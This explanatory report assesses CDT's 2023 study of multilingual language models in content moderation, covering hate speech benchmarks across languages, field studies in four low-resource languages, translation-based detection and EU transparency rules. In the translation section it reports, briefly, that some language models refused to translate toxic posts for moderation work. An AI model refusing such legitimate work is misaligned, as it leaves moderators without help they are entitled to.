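The most alarming result in *Lost in Translation* is that in some languages multilingual models detect hate speech no better than chance. It comes from Lin and colleagues at Meta, who tested XGLM, a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 languages, and a similarly sized version of GPT-3, whose training text was 93% English. For each of five languages, they used 1,000 tweets, half of them hateful, so random guessing would score about 50%.

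The researchers did not fine-tune the models for the task. They put the words "The sentence is" in front of each tweet and compared how probable the model found ten possible descriptions. Five of these, such as "normal" and "acceptable", counted as a verdict of harmless, and five, such as "racist" and "abusive", as a verdict of hate speech. They ran the test with no labelled examples in the prompt and again with four. With the prompt in English and the tweets in their original language, the accuracy scores were:

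| Language | XGLM, no examples | XGLM, four examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 50.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% |
| Italian | 60.4% | 50.7% | 61.8% | 54.8% |
| Portuguese | 50.8% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 53.2% |
| Polish | 47.0% | 51.0% | 58.7% | 54.5% |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 50.7% | 55.6% | 53.7% |

With 1,000 tweets, a program that guessed at random would usually score between 47% and 53%, so several of these results are no better than chance. The accuracy figures also don't show some of XGLM's strange behaviour. With no examples, it caught 95.8% of the hateful Spanish tweets, but its accuracy of 53.1% implies that it also flagged about 90% of the harmless ones. When the prompt was in Polish, it caught none of the hateful Polish tweets.

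But the study is weak evidence about low-resource languages, because it did not include any. With four examples, XGLM's lowest accuracy across five scores was 50.4%, in English, the best-resourced language in the world. A more likely explanation for the low scores is that models of this size were bad at detecting hate speech from a short prompt in any language. The study also does not support distrust of translation, since its highest accuracy, 62.8%, came from an English-centred model given Polish tweets translated into English.

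The companies' own systems were also different, because developers normally train a moderation classifier on labelled examples. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the single multilingual model that Google built for Perspective. The model outperformed strong rivals on tests drawn partly from real traffic. Its errors may still have varied across languages, but a policymaker cannot judge how large they were from XGLM's scores.

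### GPT-4 in 26 languages

Most of these measurements come from models older and much smaller than GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months before *Lost in Translation* appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes testing the model in 26 languages on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In 24 of the languages, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models had scored in English.

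*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) gives some of GPT-4's scores: 85.5% in English, 83.7% in German, 80.9% in Latvian, 78.5% in Swahili and 77.5% in Welsh. Swahili is a low-resource language in CDT's table, but GPT-4 scored higher in it than the previous model, GPT-3.5, had in English (70.0%). Nicholas and Bhatia mentioned the test only to object that OpenAI had relied on questions translated from English.

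The objection is fair, because OpenAI used machine translation, and a translated exam question contains none of the slang, insults or local politics that make moderation difficult. GPT-4 also still got 22.5% of the questions wrong in Welsh, compared with 14.5% in English. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) found a wider gap for Giriama, a smaller language spoken in coastal Kenya, in which OpenAI's later o1 model scored 70.8%, compared with 88.8% in Latvian and 92.8% in English. By 2023, the suggestion that models handled low-resource languages poorly in general was already out of date, but models still handled them worse than English.

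### Recommendations

Nicholas and Bhatia ask companies to disclose which languages they use language models in, what they use them for, and which languages the training data covered. They say companies should use the models only for narrowly defined tasks and let people appeal to a reviewer who speaks the language in question. They also want companies to publish assessments of human rights risks, and to involve local speakers and other experts in labelling data and judging the results.

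The two authors were wary of a race between Meta, which had trained a translation model on more than 200 languages, and Google, which had announced a plan to cover 1,000. The number of languages a model covers doesn't measure its quality in any of them. They pointed to Uli as a better approach. For this tool, two Indian nonprofits brought in experts on gender-based and communal violence to label posts in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English.

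*Lost in Translation* argues that research funders should support groups that already work on particular languages, such as Masakhane for African languages. English benefits from a cycle in which datasets make research easier, and research creates demand for more datasets. To start that cycle, most other languages need funding for data, annotators, tests and conferences all at once. Companies could help by sharing more of their non-English training data. Researchers should develop better ways to trace a model's mistakes and study how its use affects the people who speak each language.

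Governments should never rely solely on these models to decide matters such as immigration status, social services or pretrial detention. Even when they use a chatbot only to give out public information, they should test it in every language it serves and keep human staff available.

Nicholas and Bhatia also argue that governments should not require companies to filter content automatically, whether directly or through removal deadlines so short that only software could meet them. They give two main reasons. Because the software is imprecise, a mandate would lead companies to remove lawful speech, such as a journalist's report that quotes a slur. And a government could use a filtering system to suppress dissent. More accurate models would weaken the first reason but not the second, since they would also be better at finding a government's critics.

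Without mandates, companies would still have to decide what to do voluntarily. If they wait until a tool works well in Amharic or Burmese, speakers of those languages may go years without protection that English speakers already have. If they use it sooner, the same people are harmed by its errors. Nicholas and Bhatia call this a "wicked problem" and want international bodies to bring governments, companies and affected users together to decide when the risk is worth taking.

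## Use of the 2023 report and tests of its claims

Most people who use *Lost in Translation* cite it for one general point, that automated moderation works worse outside English. Two recent examples are *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which studies X's Community Notes in Greek, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which examines whom safety systems protect. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, repeated the warning that models may carry English values into other languages. A Canadian website for people who work with immigrants and refugees reposted CDT's announcement of Nicholas and Bhatia's findings. Nicholas and Bhatia wrote an article for WIRED, and Hult (2025) quoted Bhatia in a Fortune piece on AI and smaller languages.

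No platform or government appears to have publicly credited the report with a policy change, and no one appears to have published a direct rebuttal. The strongest contrary evidence comes from researchers who were not replying to CDT. Their tests found that software sometimes detects hate speech better in other languages than in English.

### Who should pay for better data

In *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, a September 2023 commentary in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety, Nicholas and Bhatia argued that a free-rider problem explained why nobody was closing the gap in training text. Companies train their models mostly on text from the public web, which any rival can also use. A company that paid for good Tigrinya text would therefore bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. It would also be unlikely to earn the money back if most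 speakers of the language lived in poor countries.

Academics have their own reasons to focus on English, since the prestigious journals and conferences are in English. Of 5,290 papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics published between May 2022 and January 2023, 4,720 named no language in the abstract, which nearly always means that the paper is about English. Another 311 named English, and 27 named German, the next most common language.

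The free-rider argument fits web text better than moderation data. A platform's rivals have no access to its private posts or its moderators' decisions, so a company that paid for better labels in Amharic could keep most of the benefit. Nicholas and Bhatia mention private user data only in a footnote, as a source that raises legal, privacy and public relations problems. For the large platforms, the low commercial value of many languages is probably a better explanation.

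Nicholas and Bhatia proposed that governments, foundations and the companies' research funds pay local experts. The closest precedent was LORELEI, a US military research program that spent $26 million between 2015 and 2020 on software for humanitarian work in low-resource languages. It produced many good datasets, but the money went only to large American universities and defence contractors. The program aimed to build a system that could adapt quickly to any new language, and Nicholas and Bhatia thought this emphasis on breadth suited basic translation better than moderation.

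They preferred to fund existing networks, such as IndoNLP for Indonesian languages and AmericasNLP for the Indigenous languages of the Americas, and to sponsor conferences and competitions. They wanted to follow the example of EVALITA, an Italian event where researchers submit datasets for new tasks, such as identifying misogyny, and others compete to build the best system. Google has used some of these datasets to evaluate and improve its Italian moderation. They also wanted social scientists to study the harm that poor moderation does in particular languages.

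### CDT's studies of four languages

CDT then studied how moderation works in practice in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua. CDT (2024) covered Maghrebi Arabic first, and Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), *Content Moderation in the Global South*, later compared the results. The team surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, interviewed 69 people, including moderators and company staff, and held roundtables with 39 language technology experts. They also ran five focus groups in the Maghreb with 25 users and content creators.

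About 41% of survey respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The share was 58% for Tamil, 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Kiswahili. These numbers are weak evidence about moderation errors. CDT's local partners distributed the survey, so respondents were not a random sample, and some of the removed posts may have broken the rules. A low removal rate can also mean that a platform barely moderates the language.

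In interviews, a representative of one social media company told CDT that it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. This surprised many of the experts, who did not think the technology was ready. Some users had noticed that Quechua posts often went unmoderated, and switched to Quechua to say things that a platform might remove in Spanish. In the Tamil study, moderators had to judge posts that software had translated into English, without knowing the original language.

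Human reviewers had trouble with local context too. Companies gave Tunisian moderators posts from the Gulf, in a dialect they knew less well, and Kenyans handled most of the Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania. Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. So letting users appeal to someone who speaks their language, as the 2023 report advises, may not be enough if that person comes from another country and has only seconds to decide.

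Some failures came from policy rather than a lack of language skills. Tamil users said that platforms left up caste-based harassment because the platforms' policies, written in the United States, did not list caste as a protected characteristic. A more accurate classifier would not help, because it would enforce the same policy.

The experts agreed with the 2023 report that training data was scarce, and added that the available text often did not resemble what people post. Young Kenyans write in Sheng, a fast-changing variety of Kiswahili. Many Tamil speakers use Latin letters and mix in English, while much of the Tamil training text comes from government documents and classical literature. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts about the same four languages and concluded that the problem had social and political causes as well as a scarcity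 of data.

### Hate speech detection on newer models

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of detection across languages. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets posted on a single day in September 2022, in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The tweets were a representative sample rather than a balanced test set, and an average of 0.29% were hateful across the languages.

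The researchers tested Google's Perspective, several open models and GPT-5.1, which they prompted without examples. In every language, a system that caught most of the hate speech also flagged a great many harmless tweets. The systems did particularly badly in the non-European languages, as CDT would have expected. But they also did worse in English than in several other European languages, so the most training text did not guarantee the best results.

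The models were not reliable enough to remove posts by themselves, but they were useful for deciding which posts people should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets scored highest by the best conventional model for each language. At the average base rate, roughly one in 22 of these tweets would be hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. In a simulation, about 1,000 moderators reviewing German tweets in this order could prevent most engagement with hate speech. Arabic tweets required at least ten times as many moderators, partly because detection was worse.

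All eight are major languages on Twitter, though some researchers class Indonesian as low-resource. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, came closer to the languages CDT was worried about. They ran 12 models on short test sentences in eight languages and varieties of Southeast Asia. The scores are F1, a combined measure of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

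A perfect classifier scores 100. The table gives results for four of the models before any extra training. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini are commercial models, while Gemma and Pangea are open.

| Language | o3 | Gemini | Gemma | Pangea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 89.0 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 68.3 |
| Vietnamese | 87.6 | 79.8 | 83.1 | 73.9 |
| Tamil | 86.0 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 56.8 |
| Malay | 85.9 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 67.4 |
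| Mandarin | 83.3 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Singlish | 83.1 | 79.9 | 74.5 | 64.2 |
| Tagalog | 82.6 | 78.5 | 77.3 | 53.8 |
| Thai | 80.2 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 57.1 |

The choice of model mattered more than the language. In Tagalog, o3 scored 29 points higher than Pangea, whose developers had not trained it on Tagalog, but o3's own best and worst languages were only 9 points apart. o3 even scored higher in Tamil than in Mandarin or Singlish, the English-based speech of Singapore, though the comparison is not quite fair because the Mandarin and Singlish tests included extra sentences with disguised spellings. The study did not test standard English, so it did not measure the gap between English and the other languages.

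*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) found a fairly small gap between languages. The best model for each language scored an F1 of 87 in English, 85 in Spanish and 81 in Urdu. The best model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for English and Spanish and Qwen 2.5 72B for Urdu, and both are now old. All three scores are far better than the near-random results that CDT cited in 2023.

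A model that scores well on test sentences may still not be ready for live posts. About two-thirds of the sentences that Ng and colleagues generated were hateful, compared with fewer than one in 300 tweets in the study by Tonneau and colleagues. The models that Ng and colleagues tested also had particular trouble with slang, negation and posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. The models that Tonneau and colleagues tested had trouble with quotation too, so scarce training text does not explain every mistake about context.

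Labelled data can improve models a great deal. Ng and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models on about 44,000 labelled texts, with no more than 5,000 from any one dataset. The score of Sealion, a model built for Southeast Asia, rose from 58.4 to 74.0 in Tagalog. Gemma's score rose from 74.5 to 86.2 in Singlish but fell from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. These results support Nicholas and Bhatia's case for funding datasets and are a good reason to retest every language after changing a model.

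### Native and translated tests

Many developers still test their systems on translated English. *AprielGuard* (2025) tested a moderation model in other languages by machine-translating English safety tests, because good multilingual ones were scarce. Experts at CDT's roundtables said platforms relied on translated tests too. Such tests tend to leave out local slang and insults.

Ng and colleagues began with 655 English sentence templates, but had native speakers correct or replace the machine translations and asked local experts which groups and slurs to include. They did not set out to test sentences that mix languages, which are common online in the region.

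Other researchers have relied on native speakers from the start. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes two such projects: Multilingual HateCheck, for which native-speaking experts wrote test cases in ten languages, and AfriHate, a collection of datasets labelled by local speakers in 15 African languages. Performance on AfriHate depended heavily on the language. This supports CDT's claim of unequal performance better than the 2021 hate speech study CDT relied on, which covered no low-resource languages.

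### Translating posts into English

CDT's 2023 report warned that translation introduces errors, but a platform with no classifier for a language may have no better option. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a team at Meta and two universities compared classifying text in its original language with translating it into English first. They used posts and comments in 17 languages that people had labelled as toxic or not. Translating first worked better than the best available classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages when that classifier had been trained on a different kind of text, but in only three of seven when it had been trained on the same kind.

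Translation helped more for languages with more text and better translation software, so it helped least for the languages where developers have the fewest alternatives. Some large language models refused to translate the toxic posts that translation was meant to help detect. Extra training on translation reduced the refusals but could make detection worse in low-resource languages.

Translation can also change how severe a text seems. The University of Portsmouth (2023) reported that 500 Russian messages from a Kremlin-linked Telegram channel received lower toxicity scores when translated. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared a model's judgements of answers in their original language and in English translation. The judgements were close for languages with more resources, but the model judged Zulu answers to be more supportive of limiting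 rights when they were translated. Translation is therefore a reasonable stopgap for finding posts that a person should read, but a risky basis for removing them, especially in a language like Quechua.

### When more languages help

Recent measurements also soften the report's claim about the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages makes a model worse. *ATLAS* (2025) found that the curse was mild and that transfer between languages partly offset it. To add languages without losing performance, developers need both more data and a larger model, but model size matters more.

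*English is Not All You Need* (2026) studied the later stage of training in which developers adapt an existing model to particular tasks. For Qwen and Gemma models of several sizes, training on more languages generally improved results or left them unchanged, and low-resource languages gained the most. Only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, showed a clear decline, which occurred on one of two tasks when training covered more than four or five languages.

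Small models are still a concern because they are cheap to run on huge numbers of posts. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested a compact model that rewrites informal spelling in standard form. Most languages did best when the model learned only one to four languages. A company can avoid much of this problem by paying for a larger model, but a larger model does not supply the missing text or labels.

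### What platforms disclose

The European Union has come closest to requiring the openness that Nicholas and Bhatia asked for. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official language. A 2024 regulation, quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), specifies "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and requires companies to explain their method. Companies cannot calculate recall from removed posts alone, so they also have to check a sample of the posts that stayed up.

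The first reports in the common format covered the second half of 2025. The European Commission said the format made it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, were more critical of the reports from eight large platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. A second round followed in August 2026, according to *User languages and the Digital Services Act*, a blog post by Checkstep, which sells moderation software.

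The overall figures are hard to interpret:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook could report 100% accuracy, presumably after rounding, while missing nearly half of the content its systems should have caught. This is possible when harmful posts are rare. YouTube's recall is so low that it may reflect an unusual way of counting. An outside check was also less favorable than most of these figures. Davies (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that handles users' disputes, found that platforms systematically failed to enforce their own hate speech rules.

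It is often unclear whether software made a moderation decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but listed no decision as fully automated in the EU's public database. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it made them almost instantly. Companies disclose even less about their use of large language models. Staff told Elswah and colleagues that companies had adopted such models for Spanish and Quechua. In 2025, CDT was still asking platforms to tell users whether the tool used to assess a post had been trained on the post's language.

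According to a summary of *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, YouTube assigns proportionally more moderators to most EU languages than to English. Global South languages receive on average 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X.

The EU's rules on accuracy will not fill this gap. They require platforms to report error rates for Maltese and Irish, in which they may have very few posts, but not for Tamil or Kiswahili, which each have about 80 million speakers.
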